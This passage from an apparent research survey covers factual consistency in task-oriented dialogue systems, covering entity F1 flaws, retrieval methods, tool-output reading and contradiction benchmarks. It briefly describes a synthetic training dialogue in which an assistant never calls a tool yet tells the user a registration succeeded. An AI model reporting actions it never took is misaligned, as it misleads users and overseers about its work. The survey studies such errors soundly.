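With three hops, or readings of the memory, entity F1 on the car dataset was 33.4, against 22.7 for a simpler copying network. Most of this gain came from the memory and the pointer rather than from repeated reading, since a single hop already gave 32.4. Six hops gave only 23.6. On navigation questions, the score fell from 24.6 with one hop to 20.0 with three and 4.4 with six.

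In one test dialogue, a driver asked when the tennis was, and the calendar listed both tennis and a lab appointment on Tuesday at 11am. A network with ordinary attention replied that the lab appointment was on Tuesday at 11am, which agreed with the table but did not answer the question (QI). The three-hop system answered correctly, and the six-hop system put the tennis on Monday (KBI). Entity F1 counts both errors the same way, as entities that don't match.

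The scores are also hard to compare between papers. The key-value network of 2017 scored 48.0 on the same dataset, but Madotto and colleagues point out that this figure was calculated with actual times replaced by general labels, such as "football_time", which a network can get right without finding the right row.

### Selecting one row first

Qin and colleagues' 2019 KB-retriever tests whether systems mix values from different rows because they choose from the whole table again at every word. It chooses one row per reply, and the generator can use only that row.

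It works as follows. The system adds up the word vectors of the conversation to get a query, and the cell vectors of each row to get a vector for the row. A three-hop memory network compares them and gives each row j a probability aⱼ. The system keeps only the most probable row:

Tⱼ = 1 if j = argmaxᵢ aᵢ, and 0 otherwise

In a second step, the system scores the columns while it writes the reply, using their names and the words written so far. It multiplies each cell's column score by the 0 or 1 of its row and adds the result to the scores of the candidates for the next word. After "Valero is located at", the address column scores highest, and multiplying by 0 removes that score from every address but Valero's. In one example that Qin and colleagues plot, 200 Alester Ave gets a probability of 0.817 and the other four cells of Valero's row share the rest.

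This design depends on the paper's finding that a single row usually supports the whole reply. Weather had the lowest share of such replies, at 80%, but counting paraphrases such as "not rainy" for "sunny" raises it to 99%. The design still could not produce a reply that compares two gas stations.

Nobody had labelled which row each reply was based on, so Qin and colleagues tried two ways to train the retriever. The first, distant supervision, uses as the label the row with the most values that occur anywhere in the dialogue. Valero's row has four matches (its name, address, type and road block), while the row for Teavana, a tea shop, has one, because there is a road block near it too. Every turn gets the same label, which will be wrong for some turns if the driver asks about a second place.

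The second method trains the retriever together with the generator. Picking the maximum is an all-or-nothing step, so the generator's errors cannot tell the retriever which way to adjust. During training, a smooth approximation called Gumbel-Softmax takes its place:

Tⱼ ≈ exp((ln aⱼ + gⱼ) / τ) / Σᵢ exp((ln aᵢ + gᵢ) / τ)

The g terms are random noise, and a small τ pushes each value towards 0 or 1. Qin and colleagues first trained the retriever by distant supervision and then refined it this way.

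They also measured consistency directly, on navigation replies that contain several entities. They counted a reply as consistent if all its entities came from the database row that distant supervision picked. Human experts separately rated correctness from 1 to 5.

| System | Entity F1, car dataset | Entity F1, CamRest | Consistent replies (%) | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying network | – | – | 21.2 | 4.14 |
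| Mem2Seq | 33.4 | 42.4 | 38.1 | 4.29 |
| DSR | 51.9 | 53.6 | 70.3 | 4.59 |
| KB-retriever, distant supervision | 51.9 | 58.0 | 65.8 | 4.53 |
| KB-retriever, Gumbel-Softmax | 53.7 | 58.6 | 72.1 | 4.64 |

The best version of the KB-retriever leads in every column of the results table, but the evidence that selecting a row helps is weaker than this suggests. DSR, a 2018 system that attends to the whole database without a row mask, reached 70.3% consistency, 32 points above Mem2Seq and only 1.8 below the best KB-retriever. The KB-retriever trained by distant supervision did worse than DSR. The systems also differ in other ways, so comparing the same network with and without the mask would have been a better test.

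A system restricted to one row is consistent only 72.1% of the time, partly because the measure also counts a reply as inconsistent if it takes everything from a single row other than the labelled one. The published formula also only sets the column scores of the other rows to zero, which does not necessarily rule those rows out. The figure therefore combines choosing the wrong row with mixing rows. When Qin and colleagues increased the size of the table from one row to five, consistency fell, which either kind of error could explain.

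### Good retrieval, poor replies

Two later experiments suggest that similar records are a problem in themselves. *Constraint based Knowledge Base Distillation in End-to-End Task Oriented Dialogs* examined an earlier system and found that it had learned very similar vectors for entities of the same type. If the vectors for "Alex" and "Ana" are very similar, a question about dinner with Alex also retrieves the dinner with Ana. The paper's system, CDNET, adds a penalty for such similarity during training. Without the penalty, its score (a version of entity F1) fell from 68.4 to 65.4 on CamRest and from 62.9 to 62.2 on the car dataset. Since only the penalty changed, this is fairly strong evidence that the penalty helps a little.

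Shen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieval-Generation Alignment for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue System*, studied systems with a separate retriever and generator. They pooled the small tables that come with each MultiWOZ dialogue into one knowledge base of 223 records, then fed the output of six retrievers to several generators. They measured each retriever by Recall@7, the share of cases in which the right record is among the seven retrieved. Recall@7 ranged from 75.51% for BM25, a standard keyword search, to 100% for an "oracle" that used the dialogue's own small table.

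Better retrieval did not reliably produce better replies. Two of the generators, Q-TOD and FiD, had a lower entity F1 with the oracle's records than with those of a weak retriever. Shen and colleagues call this retrieval-generation misalignment. After examining the errors qualitatively, they suggest this happens because the retrieved records are nearly identical and a generator trained mostly on ordinary words never learns to tell them apart.

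The oracle result fits this explanation because the records in a dialogue's own table are especially alike. According to *Multi-Grained Knowledge Retrieval for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog*, that table holds all the records that meet the user's goal. The same fact also suggests a less worrying explanation. When several hotels are suitable, a generator may recommend a different one from the reference reply and lose points without contradicting anything. A weak retriever that finds only one suitable hotel would prevent this. Entity F1 cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

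Shen and colleagues' own system, MK-TOD, has two remedies. One is to train the retriever on how useful each record is to the generator. For a conversation c, a reference reply r and retrieved records eᵢ, the loss is

L = −ln Σᵢ q(eᵢ | c) · p(r | c, eᵢ)

where q is the retriever's probability for a record and p is the generator's probability of the reply given that record. Suppose the retriever gives two hotels 0.5 each, and the reply has a probability of 0.2 given the first and 0.02 given the second. The first hotel contributes 0.10 of the total of 0.11, or 91%. As this is more than the retriever's 50%, training raises the first hotel's score and lowers the second's.

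The other remedy is to give the generator each record's rank, the retriever's confidence in it (low, middle or high), and whether it has already come up in the conversation. These cues can be special tokens or phrases such as "The top-1 recalled". A third variant omits the cues and trains the generator to assign a higher probability to the reference reply when given a highly ranked record than when given none.

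The gains were modest. With T5-Base, a small language model, as the generator, the three variants scored between 50.35 and 51.35 on MultiWOZ, against 50.87 for the best earlier system of the same size. Removing the retriever's new loss lowered the score by 0.3 to 0.8 points. The cues made entity F1 follow retrieval quality more closely, but in the oracle condition they labelled the right record as ranked first with high confidence and all the others as low confidence, so a generator could improve there by trusting the labels, without getting any better at telling records apart. Outside that condition, the right record ranked first about 81% of the time, so following the rank is sensible, but it passes the retriever's mistakes on to the user.

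### ChatGPT with the right record in view

Shen and colleagues also gave ChatGPT the retrieved records, with a few example dialogues. On MultiWOZ, the seven retrieved records included the right one 92.74% of the time, but ChatGPT's entity F1 was only 30.31. With cues written in words, it scored 32.04, while T5-Base, a far smaller model, scored 50.69 with such cues and a retriever of the same recall. Searching the large KB was a minor part of the problem, because ChatGPT still scored only 32.87 when given each dialogue's own small table.

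ChatGPT's entity F1 of 30.31 may be low partly because it mentions different facts from the crowd workers, so the score isn't strong evidence that it misreads most of what it is given. Entity F1 doesn't count ordinary words, so paraphrasing doesn't lower the score, but giving a phone number where the crowd worker gave none does. T5-Base had trained on 1,839 dialogues from the same dataset and could learn which facts the workers usually mention, while ChatGPT had only a few examples.

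In *Synergizing In-context Learning with Hints for End-to-end Task-oriented Dialog Systems*, Saley, Das and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict which types of entity the reference reply would contain, how long it would be and whether it would end the conversation. They added these predictions to ChatGPT's instructions as hints, and also used them to choose two similar example dialogues. A hint might limit the reply to a hotel's name, for example, without specifying which hotel. On MultiWOZ, entity F1 rose from 40.2 to 52.99, closing almost nine tenths of the gap to MAKER, a trained system that scored 54.72.

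A rough calculation shows where the gain came from. F1 is twice the number of matching entities divided by the number in both sets of replies. On average, a reference reply had 1.49 entities, a ChatGPT reply without hints 2.92 and one with hints 2.14. The number of matching entities per reply was therefore about

- without hints: 0.402 × (2.92 + 1.49) / 2 ≈ 0.89
- with hints: 0.530 × (2.14 + 1.49) / 2 ≈ 0.96

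So ChatGPT without hints already gave nearly as many of the expected entities, but it added about 2.0 others per reply instead of 1.2. If the matches had stayed at 0.89 and only the extras had gone, the score would still have risen to about 49, which is two thirds of the improvement. (This assumes that the averages count entities the way the score does.)

Differences in what to mention therefore probably explain most of the gap between ChatGPT and the trained systems, but not the whole distance from 30 to 100. The two studies' figures also aren't exactly comparable, because Saley and colleagues used each dialogue's own table and different prompts. On the car dataset, ChatGPT scored 70.25 with Saley and colleagues' retrieved examples and 58.11 in Shen and colleagues' experiment, so the set-up alone can make a large difference. Neither study counted how often the extra entities came from the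 wrong record, so it is unclear how many were contradictions.

### What entity F1 penalises

A dialogue from Saley and colleagues shows that the score can be badly misleading. A user asks whether any restaurants in town serve proper British food. The table lists at least six, and the person who wrote the reference answered that there were quite a few and asked which part of town the user had in mind. MAKER replied that there were none. GPT-4, without hints, named two British restaurants from the table and gave their addresses and postcodes. Because the reference contains no KB values, each value GPT-4 gave counts as an error, while MAKER's false reply adds at most one error, for the word "British".

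The same problem appears in a small example. The full table behind the Valero conversation lists two grocery stores, Willows Market at 409 Bollard St and Sigona Farmers Market at 638 Amherst St. Suppose a driver asks for the name and address of a grocery store, and the reference reply is "Willows Market is at 409 Bollard St".

| Reply | Precision | Recall | F1 | Contradicts the KB? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
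| Willows Market is at 638 Amherst St | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | yes |
| There is Willows Market | 1/1 | 1/2 | 0.67 | no |
| Willows Market is at 409 Bollard St, 5 miles away, with no traffic | 2/4 | 2/2 | 0.67 | no |
| Sigona Farmers Market is at 638 Amherst St | 0/2 | 0/2 | 0 | no |

The only false reply gets a higher entity F1 than a reply that is true and fully answers the question. A low entity F1 can mean that a system gives wrong values, omits some, adds correct ones or suggests a different venue, and these need different fixes.

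Human ratings support the same conclusion. GPT-4 with hints and MAKER scored almost the same on MultiWOZ (54.99 and 54.72), but when two annotators rated how consistent the replies were with the conversation and the KB, GPT-4 got 4.74 out of 5 and MAKER 4.29. The human reference replies got 4.51, so GPT-4 lost 45 points on MultiWOZ even though its replies were rated more consistent than the human ones.

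The paper on CDNET proposes a revised score, multiset entity F1, that does penalise repeated values. Under it, one system's score on the car dataset dropped from 62.7 to 56.7. The revised score still compares each system reply with a single human reply, so all four rows of the table above would keep their scores.

### Reading the result of a tool call

A modern agent leaves much of the row selection to the database. If it searches for moderately priced British restaurants in the centre of Cambridge, the database filters its 223 records exactly and returns the Oak Bistro, the Copper Kettle and Restaurant One Seven, among others. But these results all share the attributes the user asked for, as in Shen and colleagues' oracle condition, and the model still has to copy each value from the right record.

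Language models sometimes fail at this step. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 1,298 questions about real responses from services for hotels, car rentals, flight seats and other data. The responses were in JSON, a nested text format, and averaged 24,000 to 74,000 characters depending on the service. The best accuracy was about 77%. In a manual check of 50 failures, one of the four main types of error was taking a value from the right field of the wrong record, such as giving the area of a different type of hotel room from the one asked about. Other failures were only a matter of format, so the 23% of answers marked wrong did not all contradict the data.

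When Kate and colleagues lengthened the response from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by 7% and Mistral-large's by 91%. Keeping only the relevant parts of the response raised accuracy by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model. Models also did better when the answer came late in the response, whereas the positional mechanism that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found is strong at both ends of a list.

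The models could also write a short program to extract the answer instead of reading the response directly. Writing a program was more accurate with every model for questions that required filtering or combining records, but 10 of the 15 models did better by reading for simple look-ups. When GPT-4o switched to code, 40% of its answers to questions that combine records went from wrong to right, but 14% of its look-up answers went from right to wrong. Most questions to a booking assistant are look-ups, so code is not a general solution. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) nevertheless offers it as a ready-made component for agents.

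Length and similarity usually increase together, because a longer list of hotels also contains more hotels that are alike. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* by keeping every prompt at 300 records and about 20,000 tokens and changing only the kind of distracting record.

| Other records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
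|---|---|---|
| unrelated text | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| same subject, different attribute | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| same format, different entity | 0.889 | 0.967 |
| entity with the same surname | 1.000 | 0.983 |

A shared format did more harm than similar names. This supports Shen and colleagues' suspicion about near-identical records, and it matters for databases because the rows of a table always share a format. The evidence is limited, though, since only Claude's drop of 11 points was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 3 to 22 points) and both models date from 2025. The names may also have been too easy to tell apart, since people with the same surname still had different first names. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a harder test, in which the rows for Eve and Eli sit in a table of 308 rows, next to rows for "Ev" and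 "Elliot".

In a second experiment, Ghaffari and colleagues hid one fact among sentences from a novel, along with decoys that gave other values in the same phrasing. GPT-4o found the fact in all ten trials with 100 sentences, and in eight of ten trials at each of 300, 500 and 1,000 sentences. Every wrong answer was one of the decoys, so the model had confused values in its input rather than invented one. Their theory predicts that accuracy keeps falling as distractors are added, but it levelled off from 300 sentences.

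The effect of distractor similarity varies by task. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) tested small open models and found that making distractors more similar cut accuracy from 52.3% to 21.0% on analogies and from 87.8% to 79.7% on mathematics, but raised it from 93.8% to 97.8% on a third task, called "context".

Studies of attention to tables are no more conclusive. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) found that a model's middle layers concentrate on the relevant cells. When asked which nation won the most gold medals, the model attended to "China" and the heading "Gold". *From Table to Cell* (2026) compared attention with human judgements of which cells mattered, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ordinary left-to-right models scored 0.628, and models that attend in both directions scored 0.677. Some layers may find the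 right cell even if attention as a whole matches human judgement poorly. Neither result shows how often a model then writes the wrong value.

Tool calls have also made it easier to replace entity F1. The agent's log records what the database returned, so an evaluator can check a reply against that record instead of against what a crowd worker wrote. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a language model scores each dialogue from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.25, for consistency between the assistant's claims and the tool outputs. It scores relevance to the user's request separately. Under such a scheme, Sigona Farmers Market is as good an answer as Willows Market, and only the wrong address loses points for consistency. But consistency has a weight of 0.20 in the overall score, so an agent can rank well overall while misreporting some of what its tools return.

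## Studies of contradictions in the training dialogues

A system trained on human conversations learns to imitate them, so if the people in those conversations contradict the database, the system may learn to do the same. A training dialogue can contradict its database even when everyone answered correctly, because the table supplied with the dialogue is not always the one the person was looking at.

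### Correct replies paired with a later table

Suppose a user asks in March for an Italian restaurant, and a human agent correctly recommends La Margherita, which closes in June. In December, the company trains a system on the year's conversations and its current table. La Margherita is no longer listed, so the agent seems to have made it up. Likewise, if an agent correctly told another user in July that there was no Italian restaurant, and Prezzo opened in September, that reply looks false against the December table.

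In *DKAF*, Saley, Das and colleagues (2023) describe this problem and a way to repair the data. They explain that a company may lack the original table because it saves copies of the KB only at intervals, and because human agents often search in a separate application that does not store their queries with the conversation.

To reduce its training loss on these dialogues, a network has to memorise La Margherita as a likely answer and learn to ignore Prezzo. Suppose that in 30% of the training dialogues where the table lists a suitable restaurant, the person said there was none, and nothing in the input distinguishes these dialogues from the rest. The loss is then lowest if the network gives that reply a probability of 0.3. A network that samples its replies will wrongly tell 30% of such users that there is no suitable restaurant, while one that always picks the most probable reply will tell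 none of them this. The share of mismatched dialogues therefore doesn't reliably predict the share of contradictions.

DKAF leaves the conversations alone and edits a copy of the table for each one, so that the copy resembles the table of that day. It has three steps:

1. Row insertion. A classifier reads the conversation for facts that the table lacks, such as (Bangkok City, cuisine, Thai), and adds them as new rows. It learns from facts that appear in both the conversation and the table.
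2. Row deletion. A second model removes rows that make the person's reply look wrong.
3. Row completion. A third model fills in attributes that nobody mentioned, such as the new restaurant's rating, with the value that best explains the person's recommendations.

Nobody has labelled which rows to delete, so the second model learns by trial and reward. A separate network guesses each entity e in the human agent's replies while that entity is hidden. For a conversation d and a table K, the score is the product of the probabilities it gives to the right answers:

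ℒ(d, K) = ∏ₑ P(e | Hₑ, K)

Hₑ is the conversation up to and including the reply with the hidden entity. Deleting row ρ earns the reward

R = sgn[ℒ(d, K without ρ) − ℒ(d, K)]

which is +1 if the guesses improve and −1 if they get worse. In the paper's example, the agent recommends a restaurant called Sala Thong, but the later table also lists Na Thai, which has a higher rating. If the network gives Sala Thong a probability of 0.2 with Na Thai in the table and 0.7 without it, deleting Na Thai earns +1.

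Saley and colleagues had no dataset with known mismatches, so they simulated mismatches in two existing datasets: bAbI, whose restaurant dialogues come from a program, and the English part of BiTOD, which people wrote. They used visitor counts from Yelp to decide when a restaurant was full, and made each hotel available with a probability of 0.75. They then rewrote each training dialogue to match the table as it stood at the time of that dialogue, and paired all of them with the final table. This left 35.8% of the bAbI training dialogues and 23% of the BiTOD ones inconsistent, while the test dialogues stayed consistent.

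| System | bAbI, correct replies (%) | bAbI, fully correct dialogues (%) | BiTOD, entity F1 (KB values only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLMP | 97.87 | 73.6 | 63.3 |
| CDNET | 96.76 | 66.8 | 74.5 |
| SimpleTOD | 99.39 | 90.6 | 75.7 |
| SimpleTOD, tables edited by fixed rules | 96.28 | 53.1 | 77.3 |
| SimpleTOD, tables edited by DKAF | 99.94 | 99.2 | 83.3 |

DKAF reduced the share of inconsistent dialogues to 2.8% in bAbI and 6.94% in BiTOD. With DKAF's tables, the share of wrong replies on bAbI from SimpleTOD, a system built on the language model GPT-2, fell from 0.61% to 0.06%. The main results include no scores for the same systems trained on consistent dialogues, so the improvement with DKAF is the best measure of how much the inconsistencies harmed them. In a separate test on five versions of bAbI, SimpleTOD's accuracy fell sharply as the number of mismatches rose, and DKAF recovered much of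 the loss.

The damage was also larger than the bAbI column shows. Restaurants in that dataset have names like "resto_rome_cheap_thai_2stars", so a system can read the rating from the name without consulting the table. When Saley and colleagues replaced the rating in the name with a random letter, SimpleTOD got 49.7% of dialogues fully right, and DKAF raised this to 88.6%.

The fixed rules removed every mismatch from bAbI, but SimpleTOD did far worse with them. The rules deleted every row that the conversation did not mention, 1,014 in all, while DKAF deleted 207. The edited tables no longer contain the restaurants that the agent passed over, so the network probably gets too little training in choosing between rows.

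Some of the errors are not contradictions. In one bAbI dialogue, SimpleTOD offers a six-star restaurant when it should have offered a seven-star one first, but both are in the table. In a BiTOD dialogue, however, it recommends Falafel TLV, which is not in the table. This is a knowledge base inconsistency (KBI), which one would expect from a network that has memorised names.

SimpleTOD learned from the same conversations each time and only the tables changed, so the experiment is good evidence that mismatched tables cause errors. It cannot show how common such mismatches are in a real company's records.

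### Labels and familiar names in MultiWOZ

MultiWOZ contains unintended errors. Labruna and colleagues found inconsistencies in about 10% of the dialogues they sampled, but most audits have examined the dataset's labels, which record what the user wants at each turn. Version 2.1 corrected the labels in over 40% of turns, and version 2.2 changed about 17% of the labels. Researchers still rely on the dataset. *Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2026) calls it the de facto standard for testing state tracking.

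In *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ*, Qian, Beirami and colleagues (2021) looked for similar situations with different labels. In two dialogues, for example, the user asks for architecture in the town centre, the system suggests All Saints Church, and the user asks for details. One crowd worker recorded the church as the attraction the user wanted and the other did not. Qian and colleagues corrected the test labels by hand and the rest with scripts, which changed more than 70% of the dialogues.

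The corrections raised the joint goal accuracy of DST-BART, a state tracker, from 56.0% to 67.4%. Joint goal accuracy is the share of turns in which every slot is right. Part of this gain comes from the new test labels, because some answers that were wrong under the old labels now count as right. End-to-end systems that never use the labels cannot learn the labelling errors.

The audit also found that Cambridge is the destination in about half of the train dialogues, although there are 13 possible destinations. In one test dialogue, a user asks for a train on Wednesday, and SimpleTOD records Wednesday and also Cambridge, which nobody has mentioned. A booking system that used this record would search for a journey the user never requested.

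To find out how much models rely on familiar names, Qian and colleagues replaced the entities in the test dialogues with ones absent from the training data. For example, "bridge guest house" became "best western of long beach". DST-BART's joint goal accuracy fell from 56.0% to 27.0%. In one altered dialogue, the system offers the Hotel Kings Cross and the user accepts, but the model records "a and b guest house", a name that appears nowhere in the conversation.

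This shows that the model depended heavily on names from its training data. The 29 points don't measure how often it invents names, because a turn also counts as wrong if the model leaves out an unfamiliar one. Qian and colleagues kept the imbalance in the training data because it partly reflects real life, so they did not test whether more balanced data would prevent the errors. The result is now mainly of historical interest because current agents are far larger than DST-BART, which has only 400 million parameters.

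### Datasets or models

Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) made the most direct attempt to determine how far the data and the models are each to blame, but they studied chat rather than bookings. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* examined three datasets of knowledge-grounded chat, in which a speaker receives a short text and talks about its subject. Two linguists checked 200 human replies from each dataset against the text, then did the same for replies from three models trained on the data.

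| Replies with unsupported content (%) | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA | 68.5 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| CTRL | 36.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

GPT-2's rate was 15 to 19 points higher than people's on every dataset, so imitation of the training data alone cannot explain its errors. The study suggests several other causes, including exposure bias and random sampling of words, but does not test them. Smaller gaps in the table are less certain because each figure is based on 200 replies. The 6.5-point gap between DoHA and people on Wizard of Wikipedia, for example, could be due to chance.

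CTRL, which is trained to favour objective, supported sentences, did much better than people on Wizard of Wikipedia, but 42.0% of its replies there were "uncooperative", usually because it copied large parts of the text without fitting them to the conversation. In a booking system, such a reply would match the KB but not answer the question.

These rates do not apply to booking dialogues. Dziri and colleagues counted a reply as unsupported if the text did not fully support it, even if it was true. About half of the unsupported human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia expressed feelings, opinions or personal experience. For example, one speaker who is asked about surfing replies "I absolutely love to surf", which does not contradict the text. A crowd worker booking a hotel room has less reason to write such replies.

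Changing the data while keeping the model is a better test of the data's role. For *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers rewrite 84.7% of the knowledgeable speaker's replies in a large part of Wizard of Wikipedia. The surfer's reply, for example, became an admission that a bot cannot surf, followed by a fact from the text. In a sample of 500 rewritten replies, 94.4% kept to the text, compared with 20.9% in the original dataset. Models trained on the new version were significantly more faithful, and the benefit extended to the other two datasets.

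*Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (2021) describes an easier remedy, discarding the bad examples. The language model T5 scored better on every automatic measure when trained on only the 12,000 examples that passed three checks than when trained on the full set. However, the checks used the same measures as the final test, which favoured the filtered version.

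### Errors in the training data for tool use

Developers now often train agents on dialogues written by language models, and recent audits have found many errors in them too. In *ToolWeave*, Khandelwal, Punnavajhala and colleagues (2026) checked 200 dialogues from each of three collections for made-up tool names, parameters and statements. The collections were ToolDial, an earlier public dataset; ToolFlow, their own reconstruction of an earlier method; and ToolWeave, their new one. They then trained Llama-3.1-70B on each collection and measured how often it completed conversations that required tools.

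| Training data | Dialogues without errors (%) | Score after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none added | – | 12.50 |
| ToolDial | 46.5 | 3.75 |
| ToolFlow | 16.5 | 23.50 |
| ToolWeave | 80.0 | 39.75 |

In one ToolFlow dialogue, a user asks the assistant to register the boundary of a field. The assistant agrees but never calls the tool. The dialogue includes a made-up tool result anyway, and the assistant tells the user that the registration succeeded. A model that learns to imitate such dialogues could confirm a booking it never made.

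But a dataset with more flawed dialogues can still produce a higher score. ToolFlow had far fewer clean dialogues than ToolDial, yet it improved the model while ToolDial made it worse. Khandelwal and colleagues attribute ToolDial's poor result to its rigid structure, with at most two tool calls per dialogue and only 21 templates. ToolWeave's advantage may likewise come partly from its more complex tasks.

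Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDataBench*, isolated the effect of errors better by adding them on purpose. They started with about 40,000 single requests, most of them paired with the correct tool call, and corrupted 42.19% of the examples. Some corruptions changed a value in the call, and others swapped the request for a different one that needed the same tool. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 70.45% when trained on a random sample of 16,000 examples from the partly corrupted data, and 81.65% when trained on 16,000 examples from the uncorrupted data. Yuan and colleagues also removed duplicates and invalid calls from the clean set, so the errors may not account for the whole 11-point difference.

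They then asked seven large language models to repair the corrupted data without telling them what was wrong. The repaired sets produced average scores of 80.82% to 81.98%, though each model could use the same test to pick its best attempt. On a second test, which gave the models no feedback, the repairs closed roughly 40% to 85% of the 5-point gap between corrupted and clean data.

Wrong values are also the hardest errors to filter out. According to *GenesisFunc* (2026), more than 80% of the errors left in its synthetic dialogues after automatic screening concerned call parameters rather than the choice of tool or the user's intention. An agent trained on such examples may send wrong queries, which can lead to QI. None of these studies measured how often the trained models misreport what a tool returns.

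### Models that did not learn from these dialogues

Flawed dialogue datasets cannot be the whole explanation, because general language models also contradict a KB without any training on those datasets. *Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue Consistency through Constraint Satisfaction* (2024) relies on this to obtain realistic inconsistencies. The researchers removed the values from MultiWOZ dialogues and had a general language model fill them in from a KB. The model may have been trained on some of MultiWOZ, which has been public since 2018, but the researchers supplied their own KBs and varied their size and contents.

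The general-purpose models that Kate and colleagues tested on real tool outputs also sometimes took a value from the wrong record. Mismatched restaurant dialogues probably didn't cause this, but faulty tool-use examples might have, since developers may have trained these models on synthetic dialogues like those in ToolFlow. Researchers could measure the effect of such examples by repeating Saley and colleagues' comparison with a current model, training it once on data with matching tool results and once on data with outdated ones.

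## Benchmarks of contradictions written on purpose

Researchers need many labelled examples to measure how well a program recognises contradictions, and writing them is quicker than waiting for a system to produce them. Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, paired sentences from chats in which people play a character. For example, "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor" form a contradiction. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, collected DECODE, a set of 17,713 chats in which crowd workers deliberately made a speaker contradict an earlier statement.

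Neither dataset has a database that a reply could contradict. CI-ToD, the benchmark that introduced the labels QI, HI and KBI, was the first to apply the idea to task-oriented dialogue. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue*, a paper from September 2026, still cites CI-ToD as the example for that field.

### Making the contradictions

Qin and colleagues started from the car-assistant conversations in KVRET. They cut each conversation off after each of the assistant's replies, which gave several shorter dialogues, and left out those that ended in a stock phrase such as "You are welcome". They then altered the final replies in three steps:

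1. A script replaced KB values in the reply with different values from the same table, which causes KBI. Applied to the Valero conversation, it could produce the familiar "Valero is located at 899 Ames Ct".
2. Annotators rewrote replies by hand to create QI or HI, with a random draw deciding which. Three other people checked that each new reply was fluent.
3. Three people labelled every finished reply for all three kinds, because one change can cause several contradictions.

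As a check, two new annotators relabelled 1,000 of the replies. Their agreement with the earlier labels, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.812, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

The result is 3,190 dialogues, of which 64.8% end in an inconsistent reply. KBI occurs in 52.1% of all dialogues, QI in 48.5% and HI in 21.4%. These add up to 122%, so an inconsistent reply has 1.9 labels on average. The percentages depend on what the script and the annotators did, so they don't show that real systems contradict the KB more than twice as often as they contradict the conversation.

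### Scores for the first detectors and for people

Qin and colleagues trained eight networks as detectors on 2,553 of the dialogues and tested them on 318. Each detector labels a reply for QI, HI and KBI. They calculated the F1 for each label and the overall accuracy, which is the share of replies with all three labels right. To measure human performance, they asked three experts to judge the replies and counted an answer as correct only if the three agreed.

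| Detector | QI F1 | HI F1 | KBI F1 | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always answers "consistent" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| always reports all three kinds | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.69 | at most 21 |
| InferSent | 0.557 | 0.031 | 0.336 | 35.6 |
| BERT | 0.691 | 0.555 | 0.740 | 50.0 |
| BART | 0.744 | 0.510 | 0.761 | 51.3 |
| People | 0.962 | 0.805 | 0.920 | 93.2 |

The top two rows are hypothetical programs that ignore their input. Their scores follow from the label percentages, assuming that the test set has the same mix of labels as the whole dataset. InferSent, a network with no pretraining on general text, hardly beats the program that always answers "consistent". BART, a small pretrained language model, is the best of the eight, but its F1 on QI and KBI is less than 0.1 above that of a program that always reports an inconsistency.

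BART's overall accuracy is far below its F1 for QI and KBI because one wrong label makes the whole answer wrong. If a detector got each label right 80% of the time, and its mistakes on the three labels were unrelated, it would get all three right for 0.8³ = 51% of the replies.

The human scores show that the order can also be reversed. This happens because F1 does not count replies correctly labelled as free of contradiction. Suppose 21 of 100 replies contain HI, and someone misses 7 of them but raises no false alarms. That person has labelled 93 replies correctly, but the F1 is only (2 × 14) / (2 × 14 + 7) = 0.80.

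HI was the hardest kind for both people and BART, partly because it is rare in this dataset, so each mistake lowers F1 more. Another reason may be that the boundary between HI and QI is unclear when a question relies on earlier turns.

### BART's mistakes

Qin and colleagues sorted BART's errors into three types and gave an example of each:

- Long table: with a table of 49 rows, BART reported a KBI that wasn't there.
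- Long history: the assistant said that the Palo Alto Medical Foundation was 2 miles away, and later in the conversation that it was 3 miles away. BART missed the HI.
- Unresolved reference: a user asked for "the address", meaning that of the Tai Pan restaurant mentioned earlier. The reply was wrong, but BART reported neither QI nor HI.

The paper doesn't count the errors of each type, so it is impossible to tell which type matters most. BART's error in the long-table example may also be due to its input limit of 512 tokens, since a table of 49 rows, with a column name next to every value, probably doesn't fit. The limit can't be the main reason for the low scores, though, because Longformer, which accepted up to 3,000 tokens, had an overall accuracy of only 49.7%.

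Long conversations may also be difficult for reasons other than length, so a better test of length is to extend the same conversation without changing the contradiction. Nie and colleagues did this for chat by inserting two random turns between the conflicting statements. In another test set, they deleted the statements that the final turn contradicted, which changed the correct label to "no contradiction". Across their tests, a detector that compared the final turn with each of the speaker's earlier turns separately was more robust than one that read the whole conversation as a single text. However, comparing turns in pairs can make pronouns harder to interpret, because a pronoun may refer to something the other speaker mentioned.

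The closest equivalent for CI-ToD is an experiment in which Qin and colleagues removed all of the conversation except the user's last query. BART's scores fell for all three kinds of contradiction. Because only the input changed, this is good evidence that the detector needs the earlier turns.

### The detector as a measuring instrument

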